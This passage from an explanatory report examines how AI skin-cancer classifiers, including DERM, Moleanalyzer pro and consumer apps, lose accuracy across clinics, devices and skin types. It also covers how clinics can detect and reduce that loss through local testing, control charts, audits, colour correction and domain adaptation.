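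DEXI, a score based on more than 66,000 dermoscopic images, has much less evidence for melanoma. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, tested it on 261 biopsied lesions, including 14 melanomas, from 178 patients. For detecting cancer, a threshold of 3.0 gave a sensitivity of 93.7% and a specificity of 75%, according to HealthDay (2026).

That sensitivity is for all skin cancers and corresponds to finding 74 of 79, so the software missed five. Anywhere from none to all five of the missed cancers could have been melanomas, so sensitivity for melanoma could be between 64% and 100%. Melanomas had a lower average score (6.0) than the other skin cancers (7.8), so they may have been more likely to fall below the threshold.

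The researchers also proposed the threshold after analysing these patients' scores. A threshold chosen this way usually does a little worse on new patients. All the patients were photographed with the same whole-body imaging system, so the study did not test DEXI with other equipment.

### Ten consumer apps

Elizabeth Zhang and colleagues at Northwestern University tested ten apps available in April 2026. They used two clinical photographs of one biopsied lesion from each of 193 patients. Of these lesions, 110 were benign and 83 were cancers or precancers, including 20 melanomas.

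The researchers wanted an app to flag at least 90% of the cancers and precancers and identify at least 80% of the benign lesions as harmless. Two apps met the first target and one met the second, but none met both (HealthDay, 2026).

| Measure | Lowest app | Highest app |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for cancer and precancer | 42.2% | 96.4% |
| Specificity for cancer and precancer | 0% | 80.0% |
| Sensitivity for melanoma | 0% | 100% |

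One app missed all 20 melanomas. Two apps flagged all 20, but each also flagged nearly 150 of the 173 other lesions (specificities of 13.9% and 14.5%). A program that flagged 86% of lesions at random would catch about 17 of the 20 melanomas, so catching all 20 at that rate is not very impressive.

The specificity target was demanding for biopsied lesions, and DERM+ would have fallen far short of it. An app might have higher specificity on ordinary moles, but that would not make the app that missed every melanoma any safer.

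The results could be worse with photographs taken at home. *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) notes that trained clinic staff took the pictures and that the sample included too few patients with darker skin. The patients came from two American cancer or university centres, where the benign lesions may have been unusually hard to judge.

The researchers did not name the apps, so users can't tell which result applies to an app on their phone. Six of the 16 apps that originally qualified had disappeared by April 2026. The test also has no comparable results on each developer's own images, so it does not show whether the apps lost accuracy on new pictures or were inaccurate from the start.

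### Comparisons between sites

Few of these studies compare one program at several clinics, but Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) followed two versions of DERM at two NHS clinics. The counts below come from Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues.

| DERM version and clinic | Melanomas flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Version A, clinic 1 | 133 of 140 (95%) | 59% |
| Version A, clinic 2 | 32 of 33 (97%) | 63% |
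| Version B, clinic 1 | 58 of 58 (100%) | 81% |
| Version B, clinic 2 | 18 of 18 (100%) | 80% |

The two clinics had similar results with each version. Specificity differed much more between versions than between clinics, although the patients may also have changed over time. A hospital can't assume that accuracy figures for one version apply to the next.

Moleanalyzer pro has had less consistent results. In *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025) tested it at two skin cancer clinics in Queensland on lesions that experienced family doctors suspected were melanoma. Two earlier studies had used the same operating threshold of 0.5.

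| Study | Melanomas flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| MacLellan and colleagues (2021) | 52 of 59 (88%) | 79% |
| Winkler and colleagues (2023) | 31 of 38 (82%) | 89% |
| Miller and colleagues, Gold Coast | 48 of 78 (62%) | 55% |
| Miller and colleagues, Townsville | 24 of 36 (67%) | 52% |

In Queensland, the AUROC was 0.615 on the Gold Coast and 0.602 in Townsville, only a little better than chance. Changing the threshold would not have fixed this. In the scale-bar experiment, the same product had an AUROC of 0.953 on unaltered pictures.

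Early cancers may account for part of the loss. Three-quarters of the Queensland melanomas were still confined to the outer layer of the skin, and the program flagged 60% of these, compared with 72% of the invasive ones. That difference could be due to chance, and even 72% is below the sensitivity in the earlier studies. MacLellan and colleagues also studied lesions that doctors removed, so the fact that the Queensland doctors tested only suspicious lesions is not enough to explain the loss. Differences in the patients, the pictures or the software version could all have contributed.

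The difference between the two Queensland clinics was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a large one. The 95% interval runs from about 14 percentage points in favour of the Gold Coast to 24 points in favour of Townsville. The results could also be similar because both clinics were unfamiliar to the program.

When a large study reports only a combined figure, readers can't tell whether one site performed badly. McLauchlan and colleagues covered 31 care pathways, but their poster gives a single sensitivity for melanoma across all of them. If 12 of the 59 missed melanomas came from one clinic that saw 60 melanomas, sensitivity there would be 80%, while the overall figure would still be 96.9%. Separate results for each clinic will matter more as use expands. Skin Analytics says DERM will go live at all 18 NHS trusts in South East England from autumn 2026.

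An evaluation by NIHR ARC KSS, a health research partnership in Kent, Surrey and Sussex, reported economic results separately for each hospital. Its model predicted higher costs and worse health at two sites, and lower costs and better health at two others. The evaluators called the study broadly inconclusive because the data were inconsistent, so these differences don't establish that DERM was less accurate at some hospitals.

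### Comparisons between devices and skin types

There is even less evidence about devices. A Dutch study by Sangers and colleagues, described in *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, tested an approved skin cancer app on 785 lesions. Sensitivity was 91.0% on iPhones and 83.0% on Android phones, a statistically significant difference. At those rates, the app would miss about 9 of every 100 cancers and precancers photographed with an iPhone, and about 17 of every 100 photographed with an Android phone. The difference could come from the cameras or from how the app processes pictures on each system.

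Hardly any of the clinical studies can compare skin types. Menzies and colleagues accepted only patients with types I to III. In Queensland, one patient had type IV skin and none had a darker type. The north-west England study recorded ethnicity instead of skin type. Of its 1,230 lesions, 16 came from patients recorded as Asian and four from patients recorded as African, and ethnicity was unknown for 195. Twenty lesions, most of them probably benign, are far too few to measure sensitivity for melanoma.

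## How can a shift be detected before and after a classifier is put to use?

When a change moves most of a classifier's scores, a clinic can detect it within a few hundred lesions, before any diagnoses arrive. A change that affects only melanomas is much harder to detect, because melanomas are rare and doctors seldom biopsy the lesions that a classifier clears.

### A test in the clinic that will use the classifier

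Before relying on a classifier, a clinic can run it alongside normal care. Staff photograph every eligible lesion, in the order patients arrive, with the clinic's own phones and dermatoscopes. The software scores each picture, but the doctors make their diagnoses without seeing the scores. The clinic fixes the operating threshold in advance and records every lesion the software can't assess.

Hiding the scores matters because doctors may agree with them too readily. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed published account of DERM in use. The doctors who made the final diagnoses in that study could see the software's output. Thomas and colleagues think this is unlikely to have caused bias, because doctors are generally sceptical of AI, but the experiments with misleading advice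 give some reason to doubt that.

The clinic should also report results separately for each site, device and skin type. To compare two cameras, staff can photograph the same lesions with both. If the new camera moves all the scores in one direction, staff can detect the shift with only a few lesions, none of which need to be melanomas. In the invented example with 10,000 lesions, a new camera lowered every score by 0.6. Suppose the difference in score between two pictures of the same lesion normally has a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 20 lesions, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.11, so a fall of 0.6 would be unmistakable. But a handful of moles can't show whether the camera affects melanomas differently.

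Specificity is easier to check by skin type than sensitivity, because benign lesions are plentiful. At the two NHS hospitals that Thomas and colleagues followed, 94 lesions on type V or VI skin had a final diagnosis, and none was a melanoma. DERM cleared 39 of the 88 benign lesions (44%). It would have cleared about 58 if its specificity had matched that for all patients, after adjusting for the version used, so it seems to have raised false alarms more often on dark skin. This is only a warning sign, because staff had not recorded the skin type for 44% of all lesions. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* describes the evidence on DERM's accuracy in people with black or brown skin as "limited".

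### How many melanomas the test needs

Suppose a classifier should flag 95% of melanomas, and a clinic wants to know whether the figure has dropped to 85%. If the classifier misses each melanoma with probability q, the probability of exactly k misses among n melanomas is:

P(k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) × qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A clinic can test a classifier on 52 melanomas and reject it if it misses six or more. This rule would wrongly reject a classifier with 95% sensitivity only 4.5% of the time, and would correctly reject one with 85% sensitivity 81% of the time. Fifty-two is the smallest number of melanomas that keeps the rate of wrong rejections below 5% and the rate of correct rejections at 80% or higher. A common approximation based on the normal distribution gives 44, but with 44 melanomas the same rule would reject a classifier with 85% sensitivity only 66% of the time.

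With five misses among 52 melanomas, the observed sensitivity is 90% and the 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 96%, so passing this test does not prove that sensitivity is 95%. A more cautious clinic could require proof that sensitivity is above 85%, which takes 59 melanomas with no more than four misses.

If 2% of lesions are melanomas, a clinic needs about 2,600 lesions to get 52 melanomas and about 2,950 to get 59. It needs that many for each site or skin type whose sensitivity it tests separately. West Suffolk, the smaller of the two hospitals in the DERM study, had 51 melanomas with a confirmed diagnosis in about 15 months.

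Thomas and colleagues suggest that dermatologists keep reviewing the lesions the software has cleared until it has met its sensitivity target for at least six months at two or more sites. Six months can be too short at a small hospital. In about that time at West Suffolk, the second version of DERM flagged all 18 melanomas, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity was 82% to 100%. If it had missed one melanoma, the lower bound would have been 74%.

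### Test images the classifier has already seen

Researchers who can't collect new lesion images often test on a second public collection. This is external validation only if the two collections don't overlap. The training images of the 2019 ISIC contest, for example, include all of HAM10000. If a team trains a network on the contest images and tests it on HAM10000, every test image may have been in the training set. If the team instead trains on HAM10000 and tests on the contest images, about 40% of the test images would also be training images.

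Overlap can also occur within one collection. In *Less Is More*, Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) checked an existing split of HAM10000 that assigned images individually to the training, validation and test sets. Of the 7,468 lesions, 765 had images in more than one set. The researchers made a new split that kept all images of a lesion together, and stored a digital fingerprint of it so that others could confirm it was unchanged. They did not measure how much the old split inflated accuracy.

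In *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection*, Alshmrani, Alotaibi and Alfakeeh (2026) report 94.7% accuracy on a fifth of the 2019 contest images, which they held back for "independent testing". They divided the images before making altered copies, so no copy of a test image entered the training set. However, different pictures of the same lesion could still appear in both sets, and the test is internal because both sets come from the same contest images.

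In *EnsembleSkinNet* (2025), Cherukuri and Vara Prasad report that their network's accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.3% in cross-validation on HAM10000 to 96.8% on the ISIC 2020 images. The overlap between HAM10000 and the ISIC 2019 images does not explain this result, because ISIC 2020 is a separate release. But melanomas are so rare in ISIC 2020 that calling every lesion in the full collection benign would be 98.2% accurate.

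Their AUROC of 0.983 on ISIC 2020 is harder to dismiss, but it needs a check for duplicate images because Oloruntoba and colleagues' three networks scored between 0.763 and 0.828 on the same collection. The 98.3% may also be too high, because Cherukuri and Vara Prasad describe a random split by diagnosis, age and sex, not by lesion.

Researchers can find overlaps by comparing the image, lesion and patient identifiers in the two collections, then searching for nearly identical pictures in case someone has renamed or cropped the files. Nobody outside the company can do this for a commercial product if its training data is secret. A local test on new patients avoids the problem.

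### Checks when the picture is taken

An image-quality check measures properties such as sharpness, brightness and whether the whole lesion is in the frame. If the picture fails, the nurse can take another while the patient is still there.

The share of failed pictures is also worth recording. In *Response* (2024), Thomas, Hyde and colleagues list why DERM did not assess 3,575 of the 14,500 cases at the two hospitals. Network or image-quality problems accounted for 498, and staff could not take a dermoscopic picture in another 153. The network and image-quality problems affected about 4% of cases in Birmingham and 2% in West Suffolk while DERM's first version was in use, and about 3% and 1% with the second version. A rise above a clinic's usual rate could mean a dirty lens, a faulty connection or a new staff member who needs training.

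A sharp, well-lit picture can still come from the wrong equipment. DERM's approved setup used polarised light, but an audit found that staff had taken a few pictures with an unapproved non-polarised attachment. Thomas and colleagues kept those pictures in their analysis. If software can read the make of the device, it can reject pictures from any device the clinic has not tested.

Out-of-distribution detection looks for images unlike the training images, whatever the reason. There are three common approaches:

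- Confidence scores. The software withholds its answer if the network's highest probability is below a set level. This is simple, but a network can be very confident about an unfamiliar lesion, as Young and colleagues' was about keratoses.
- Distance in feature space. The software measures how far a new image's features, the numbers a network extracts from it, lie from the average of the training images, or from its nearest neighbours among them.
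- Reconstruction error. A program learns to compress familiar images, or their features, and rebuild them. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones less accurately, so a large error is a warning.

A widely used measure of distance is the Mahalanobis distance, d:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new image's list of features, μ is the average list for the training images, and Σ describes how the features vary together. A difference from the average counts for more in directions where the training images vary little.

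Researchers often compare detectors by setting each to accept 95% of familiar images, then measuring how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes a detector that relies on directions in feature space along which the training images vary little. On a set of skin images whose classes looked alike, the detector beat several established methods on this measure and two others. A better benchmark ranking doesn't show how many wrong diagnoses a detector would prevent in a clinic, because a network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly or a familiar one incorrectly.

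### The CAMEO test on dark skin

In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) measured both familiarity and accuracy. They trained networks on HAM10000 to separate melanomas from other lesions. They also assembled 100 dermoscopic images of dark skin from the ISIC Archive, half of them showing melanomas, and excluded images whose identifiers appeared in HAM10000.

Their detector uses reconstruction error. From 1,500 training images, it finds the 64 directions in which the features vary most. It then rebuilds a new image's features from those directions alone and calculates:

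R² = 1 − ‖(x − μ) − r‖² / ‖x − μ‖²

Here r is the rebuilt version of x − μ, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. A perfect reconstruction gives an R² of 1. Attia and Mukherjee set the cut-off at 0.9426, so that 95% of the HAM10000 validation images counted as familiar. In a control set of 342 other HAM10000 images, 93.3% passed, compared with 63 of the 100 dark-skin images (95% interval 53% to 72%).

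The table shows accuracy for three networks. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Network | Control images | All 100 dark-skin images | 63 familiar | 37 unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions | 84.8% | 64% | 81% | 35% |
| CAMEO, trained on the same lesions plus copies with altered backgrounds | 83.6% | 66% | 79% | 43% |
| Trained on all 6,998 training images, mostly benign | 74.3% | 82% | 86% | 76% |

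The detector worked well for the first network, whose features it used. That network was right about only 13 of the 37 unfamiliar images. The third network was right about 28 of them, so withholding its answers would have discarded those correct diagnoses to avoid nine wrong ones. Attia and Mukherjee suggest that the third network's larger training set covered a wider range of images. Which images are unfamiliar depends on the network, so a clinic can't assume that a detector built for one network will suit another.

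The 37 images may have been unfamiliar for reasons other than skin colour. All 100 came from outside HAM10000, so their cameras, clinics and lesions could also have differed. Images of light skin from the same outside sources would have helped to separate these causes, but the study had none. Attia and Mukherjee tried to group the control images by skin tone using the individual typology angle, but gave up because shadows, hair and lesions made many pictures look dark.

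A second test checks whether a network's diagnosis depends on the skin around a lesion. It leaves the lesion unchanged, repaints the surrounding skin in six tones and counts how often the diagnosis changes. Over 150 lesions, the first network's diagnosis changed in 19.8% of the repainted pictures and CAMEO's in 5.4%. A developer could run this test before a product reaches clinics. The test is only approximate, because the software located the lesions poorly. On average, the area it marked and the outline drawn by dermatologists shared 42% of the total area they covered. CAMEO's steadier diagnoses also brought little benefit on real dark skin, where it was right about only two more of the 100 images.

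### Withholding answers from one group

If the same rates held in a clinic, the detector would withhold an answer from 370 of every 1,000 patients with dark skin, compared with 67 of every 1,000 patients like those in HAM10000. A human assessor would have to see the patients who got no answer. This protects them from a poor answer, but they may wait longer and, as with DERM's exclusion of palms and soles, benefit less from any time the software saves. Loosening the cut-off for dark skin would even out the rates, but it would also release the answers most likely to be wrong.

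Attia and Mukherjee argue that it is unfair to penalise a model for failing on images unlike its training data. That may be reasonable when comparing training methods, but a clinic without a detector still gets the first network's 64% accuracy on these images. A clinic with a detector needs to know both the 81% accuracy and that 37% of patients are left without an answer.

According to Skin Analytics, NICE responds to the uncertainty about DERM by recommending that a dermatologist review every patient with type V or VI skin after DERM's assessment. This review protects these patients from a false all-clear, but it also means the software alone can't discharge them.

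### Monitoring scores without diagnoses

Once a classifier is in use, the clinic sees its scores immediately but may wait weeks for a biopsy result. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 article on evaluating clinical AI, therefore recommends watching for changes in the predicted risks, the confidence levels and the images.

In the 10,000-lesion example, the share of lesions flagged falls from about 37% to 18% when the new camera lowers the scores. A control chart would reveal this quickly. The clinic counts the flagged lesions in each batch of 200 and raises an alarm if the count is more than three standard deviations from its usual value:

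200 × 0.373 ± 3 × √(200 × 0.373 × 0.627) = 74.6 ± 20.5

The rule calls for an investigation if the classifier flags fewer than 55 or more than 95 of the 200 lesions in a batch. If nothing were wrong, chance would trigger an investigation in about one batch in 370. After the camera change, the expected count is 37, so the first full batch would almost certainly trigger one. That batch would include only about four melanomas, far too few to reveal the fall in sensitivity from 95% to 85%.

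Smaller shifts take longer to detect. If the scores fell by 0.2, sensitivity would drop to about 93% and the flagged share to 30%. The chart would then need five or six batches on average, or about 1,100 lesions. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) is a little faster, at about four batches with common settings, because it adds up shortfalls from one batch to the next:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 74.6 − xₜ − k)

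Here xₜ is the number flagged in batch t, and k is a small allowance for ordinary variation. The clinic investigates when S passes a limit. A second sum can track rises in the same way. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites earlier work that used such charts to track changes in the data reaching medical AI systems.

The clinic can also monitor the images directly. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes training a second classifier to tell new images from old ones. If its AUROC stays near 0.5, it can't tell them apart and there is no sign of a shift. A high AUROC means the images have changed, but the change may not reduce accuracy. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing detectors for raising alarms over such harmless shifts.

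The flagged share can change for harmless reasons too. When the hospitals in the DERM study moved to the second version, which was meant to clear more benign lesions, the share of assessed patients the software proposed to discharge rose from 27% to 41% in Birmingham and from 18% to 25% in West Suffolk. Each clinic therefore needs its own baseline, and a new one after every update. A seasonal change in referrals could also trigger an alarm, so an alarm is only a reason to check the equipment and a sample of pictures.

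### Shifts that the chart would miss

The chart would not show even a large fall in sensitivity if only the scores for melanomas changed. Suppose the classifier flagged 100 of the 200 melanomas instead of 190, while its scores for benign lesions stayed the same. Sensitivity would fall from 95% to 50%, but the share of all lesions flagged would drop by only 0.9 percentage points. Chance alone moves that share by about 3.4 points in a batch of 200 lesions. The chart detects the camera change because it also shifts the scores of the 9,800 benign lesions.

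All monitoring without diagnoses has this weakness. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states that measuring a loss of performance without labels is impossible without further assumptions. The control chart relies on the assumption that whatever lowers the scores of melanomas also lowers those of benign lesions.

A shift confined to acral melanomas would be even harder to detect. Suppose the 10,000 lesions include 100 on palms and soles, five of them melanomas, and a change in how staff photograph feet makes the classifier miss all five. The share of all lesions flagged would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. *TRIAGE* warns that stable totals can hide a change in a small group and recommends monitoring groups separately. But even on a separate chart for palms and soles, the number flagged would fall by only five out of 100 lesions,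 which could easily happen by chance. Combining results from many hospitals would help if they all made the same change.

### Why measured sensitivity is too high

Checking a classifier's results against diagnoses measures accuracy more directly, but doctors biopsy many of the flagged lesions and few of the cleared ones. The melanomas the classifier missed are among the cleared lesions, so many are never counted, a problem called verification bias.

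In the 10,000-lesion example, the classifier flags 170 of the 200 melanomas after the camera change and clears the other 30. If doctors biopsy every flagged melanoma but only a random tenth of the cleared lesions, they will find about three of those 30. A clinic that counts only the melanomas it knows about will then calculate a sensitivity of 170 out of 173, or 98%, when the true figure is 85%.

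Because the sample is random, the clinic can correct the result by counting each melanoma found among the cleared lesions ten times. This gives the right sensitivity, 170 out of 200. But the estimate is imprecise with only three melanomas found. The 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 6 to 88, so sensitivity could be between 66% and 97%. If doctors instead biopsy only the cleared lesions that worry them, the clinic doesn't know how many times to count each melanoma they find.

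In the DERM study, a dermatologist reviewed every patient the software recommended for discharge. The first version recommended discharging 1,561 patients, and the review led to 12 skin cancer diagnoses, about one for every 130 patients. The second version recommended discharging 1,783, and the review led to none.

Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary on the study with the same title, doubt that these results are complete. Between the first version's period and the second's, the share of patients with a recorded skin cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.6% in West Suffolk. The similar falls at both hospitals suggest that many later cancers had not yet been recorded.

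In their reply, Thomas and colleagues accept that missing results could have affected the accuracy figures, particularly in the second period, and that more missed cancers may emerge. They deny that patients awaiting a biopsy were counted as benign. The second version's result of no cancers is certainly provisional. Of the patients this version recommended for discharge, the reviewer kept 734 in the urgent pathway, and the hospital then discharged only 270 of them. Some of the other 464 may still have been waiting for a diagnosis.

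Measured sensitivity also depends on which cancers are counted. The first version labelled two melanomas beneath the skin as benign. A panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert judged them unsuitable for the service because the skin above them looked normal. The study counts them among the rare cancers. Including them with the other melanomas would lower that version's sensitivity for melanoma from 95.4% to 94.3%, just below the 95% target. Leaving them out is defensible, but a clinic should set such rules before it sees which cancers the classifier missed.

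### Ways to look for missed melanomas

Once the software discharges patients without a review, a clinic has to deliberately look for missed melanomas. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that software has labelled normal. It also warns that waiting for reports of harm is unlikely to be enough, because hospitals report few problems with medical devices.

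The table shows several methods applied to the 10,000-lesion example after the camera change, when 30 of the 8,166 cleared lesions are melanomas. The audit figures are based on the assumption that a reviewer catches three of every five melanomas, as in NICE's estimate for cancers missed in triage.

| Method | Likely yield | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of a tenth of the cleared lesions | 3 melanomas in the sample, about 2 caught | Days for the review, weeks for the biopsies |
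| Audit of the tenth with scores closest to the threshold | 11 in the sample, about 7 caught | The same |
| Repeat imaging of a random tenth | 3 in the sample; catches those that have changed visibly | The interval between pictures, usually months |
| Linkage to a cancer registry | Most melanomas that doctors later diagnose | Months to years |

Auditing the lesions closest to the threshold finds the most melanomas for the same amount of work, but it leaves out melanomas with very low scores, so it can't give a fair estimate of sensitivity. A random audit can provide that estimate, so a clinic could divide its reviewers' time between the two.

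Repeat imaging requires patients to return, and some early melanomas hardly change in a few months. Registry linkage means matching the list of discharged patients against a national record of cancers. It takes no dermatologist's time and includes patients who later went to another hospital. The results come too late to stop a shift, though, and a registry may not show whether a later melanoma was the lesion in the picture or a new one.

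A search for repeat visits to the same clinic is easier but less complete. Thomas and colleagues found no cases in which a patient assessed by either version was discharged and later returned with cancer in the same lesion. But they counted a return as a miss only if it came within six months. Before these versions came into use, four lesions at the Birmingham service were found to be cancer on a second visit. Only one of those second visits came within six months of the first, so the limit would have excluded the other three.

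NICE's *Approach to research* also lists follow-up as a way to find false negatives, but warns that it may take a long time. Follow-up has its own bias, because some patients get their final diagnosis from a biopsy and others from the absence of later problems.

### What DERM's published monitoring shows

Skin Analytics monitors DERM continuously and sends quarterly reports to the hospitals that use it. In 2024, Thomas and colleagues wrote that the latest report covered about 30,000 lesions from 11 NHS deployments and that DERM was still exceeding its sensitivity targets.

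The public figures do not show whether accuracy has drifted. Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* has a section headed "Clinical performance over time", but gives only one melanoma sensitivity for the whole two years to November 2025. Separate figures for each quarter and software version would make a change visible.

The main safety benchmark is also insensitive to drift. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) recommends that 99% of the lesions that software clears should be free of melanoma. It reports 98.9% for dermatologists who see patients in person and 99.8% for DERM. According to Skin Analytics, the analysis of DERM covered 33,693 lesions, including 835 melanomas. A program that cleared all of them, missing every melanoma, would still have scored 97.5%.

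After the camera change in the 10,000-lesion example, the classifier would fail the 99% benchmark only if it missed more than 80 of the 200 melanomas, which would mean a sensitivity below 60%.

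## What reduces the loss, and by how much?

Several remedies recover part of the lost accuracy, but most have also failed or made results worse on some images. Averaging six photographs of each lesion raised ADAE's AUROC by about 0.02 in Germany. The best method for adapting a network to unlabelled images from a new source raised AUROC by about 0.09 on average. Retraining on local images may help more, though the evidence is weak.

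### Correcting the picture

A manufacturer can restrict its software to one phone and lens, as in the DERM+ study that HealthDay reported, so that new pictures resemble those used to test it. Marsden and colleagues' comparison of three phones suggests that this restriction makes the labels for individual lesions more consistent.

Standardizing equipment does not remove differences between patients. The hospital where ADAE did worst used the same phone and dermatoscope as two others where it did well.

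If clinics use different devices, software can try to correct the colours. One of the simplest methods, called grey-world, assumes that the colours in any picture average out to grey. It rescales the red, green and blue values of every pixel:

R′ = R × m/R̄,  G′ = G × m/Ḡ,  B′ = B × m/B̄

R̄, Ḡ and B̄ are the picture's average red, green and blue values, and m is the average of those three. Suppose a picture that is mostly skin has averages of 200, 150 and 130. The correction makes all three 160. If a new camera records blue 10% too strongly, the averages become 200, 150 and 143, and the correction makes all three 164. This removes the blue tint and leaves only a small difference in brightness.

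But the method can't distinguish a tint from a lesion's real colour. If a red lesion with average red, green and blue values of 200, 120 and 110 fills half the frame, the correction turns the surrounding skin slightly green, with values of 152, 169 and 164. Some melanomas without pigment are red or pink, so the correction could distort lesions that are already difficult for classifiers.

A colour chart avoids this problem. Staff photograph a card with patches of known colour, and software calculates the correction that turns the recorded colours into the true ones. The correction doesn't depend on the lesion, but it holds only for the lighting and camera settings used with the chart, so it would be unreliable on a phone that adjusts its white balance for every picture. No study described here has measured how many missed melanomas either method prevents.

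### Averaging several photographs

Small changes in angle, focus and pressure make a classifier's score vary between photographs of the same lesion. If these variations are independent, averaging the scores from n photographs divides the standard deviation due to them by √n.

In the earlier two-camera example, the difference between two pictures' scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, which means about 0.35 for each picture. Averaging six pictures reduces this to 0.14. If a melanoma's typical score is 0.2 above the threshold, the classifier would miss it 29% of the time with one picture and 8% of the time with the average of six.

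When Heinlein and colleagues averaged ADAE's predictions for six photographs of each lesion, its AUROC rose from 0.898 to 0.916. The gain was small because most of ADAE's errors did not come from differences between photographs. Even with six photographs, it did poorly at hospital 3 and on palms and soles.

Averaging can't remove an error that affects every picture equally. If a new camera lowers all the scores by 0.6, their average also falls by 0.6.

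### Changing the training images

Developers can train a network on images from more clinics, cameras and patients, so that fewer pictures are unfamiliar to it. More variety doesn't always help, though, as the network trained on mixed devices did worse in Denmark than the one trained on a single device.

Augmentation adds variety by altering copies of the training images. It takes little effort, but it covers only the changes that developers think of. Attia and Mukherjee added copies with altered backgrounds, which made their network's diagnoses steadier but hardly improved its accuracy on real images of dark skin.

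### Removing traces of ink, rulers and instruments

Developers can also train a network not to rely on a known shortcut. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tested two methods, "Learning Not to Learn" and "Turning a Blind Eye", and a hybrid of the two. All three add a second classifier that predicts from the network's features whether the picture contains ink or a ruler, or which instrument took it. Training then adjusts the features so that the second classifier fails while the main classifier can still diagnose the lesion.

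"Turning a Blind Eye" does this with a confusion loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce:

L = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here n is the number of instruments and each p is the probability that the second classifier assigns to one of them. With eight instruments, the penalty is lowest, at 2.08, when every probability is one-eighth, meaning the classifier cannot tell which instrument took the picture. If it assigns 93% to one instrument and 1% to each of the others, the penalty is 4.04. Training adds a small multiple of this penalty to the usual penalty for a wrong diagnosis.

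The methods worked well against ink and rulers. On pictures with ink marks, "Learning Not to Learn" raised the AUROC from 0.902 to 0.957. On pictures with rulers, the hybrid raised it from 0.831 to 0.958. Results on the same lesions without marks hardly changed. But Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei had exaggerated the bias in the training images, so the gains would probably be smaller for an ordinary network. The methods also require someone to label the ink or rulers in every training image.

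Removing traces of the camera had mixed effects. The training images had no reliable record of which camera took them, so the researchers sorted them into eight groups by image size instead. The table shows the AUROC of two similar network designs before and after applying the removal method, "Turning a Blind Eye".

| Test images | ResNeXt-101 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, dermoscopic | 0.819 → 0.817 | 0.802 → 0.746 |
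| MClass, dermoscopic | 0.853 → 0.908 | 0.877 → 0.809 |
| Atlas, clinical photographs | 0.616 → 0.674 | 0.606 → 0.541 |
| Asan, clinical photographs | 0.768 → 0.857 | 0.704 → 0.617 |
| MClass, clinical photographs | 0.744 → 0.768 | 0.819 → 0.808 |

The same method helped ResNeXt-101 on four of the five test sets but harmed ResNet-101 on all five. It raised the AUROC in six of ten dermoscopic comparisons across the study's five network designs.

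Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei focused on ResNeXt-101 because it had the highest scores on three of the test sets. Choosing a design by its test scores tends to overstate its benefit on new images. The dermoscopic MClass set has only 20 melanomas, so a gain of 0.055 there could also be partly due to chance.

A more basic risk is that removing features that identify the instrument also removes signs of disease, which would make the diagnosis worse. This could happen if one instrument photographed most of the advanced melanomas.

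### Adapting to unlabelled images from a new clinic

Unsupervised domain adaptation uses labelled images from the original source and unlabelled images from the new clinic. This is convenient because a clinic can collect images much faster than biopsy results.

Moment-matching methods adjust the network until the features of the two sets of images have similar statistics, such as the same average. Adversarial methods add a second classifier that predicts which source an image came from, and train the network to produce features that make those predictions less accurate, much as in the work on instruments.

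*Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification* (Chamarthi, Maron and colleagues, 2023) compared eight such methods on eleven dermoscopic datasets. The network learned to separate melanomas from nevi on one dataset, 4,699 HAM10000 images of lesions on the body in patients over 30. The other ten differed from it in image source, patient age or lesion position. The New York images came from Memorial Sloan Kettering.

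| New images | Melanomas | AUROC without adaptation | AUROC range with the eight methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, aged 30 or under | 25 | 0.65 | 0.64–0.74 |
| HAM10000, head and neck | 99 | 0.74 | 0.79–0.87 |
| HAM10000, palms and soles | 15 | 0.82 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Barcelona, body | 1,918 | 0.65 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Barcelona, aged 30 or under | 71 | 0.58 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Barcelona, head and neck | 612 | 0.61 | 0.65–0.77 |
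| Barcelona, palms and soles | 192 | 0.62 | 0.69–0.73 |
| New York, body | 565 | 0.51 | 0.52–0.64 |
| New York, aged 30 or under | 37 | 0.60 | 0.52–0.60 |
| New York, head and neck | 175 | 0.57 | 0.59–0.63 |

The best method, an adversarial one called ADDA, raised the average AUROC over the ten datasets from 0.635 to 0.727. The weakest, a moment-matching method called DAN, reached only 0.652.

Chamarthi and colleagues put more weight on AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of flagged lesions that are melanomas as sensitivity rises. Random guessing would score the share of melanomas in the dataset. Changes in AUPRC ranged from a 21% fall to an 89% rise. The largest rise, from 0.19 to 0.36, was in young Barcelona patients, 8% of whose lesions were melanomas.

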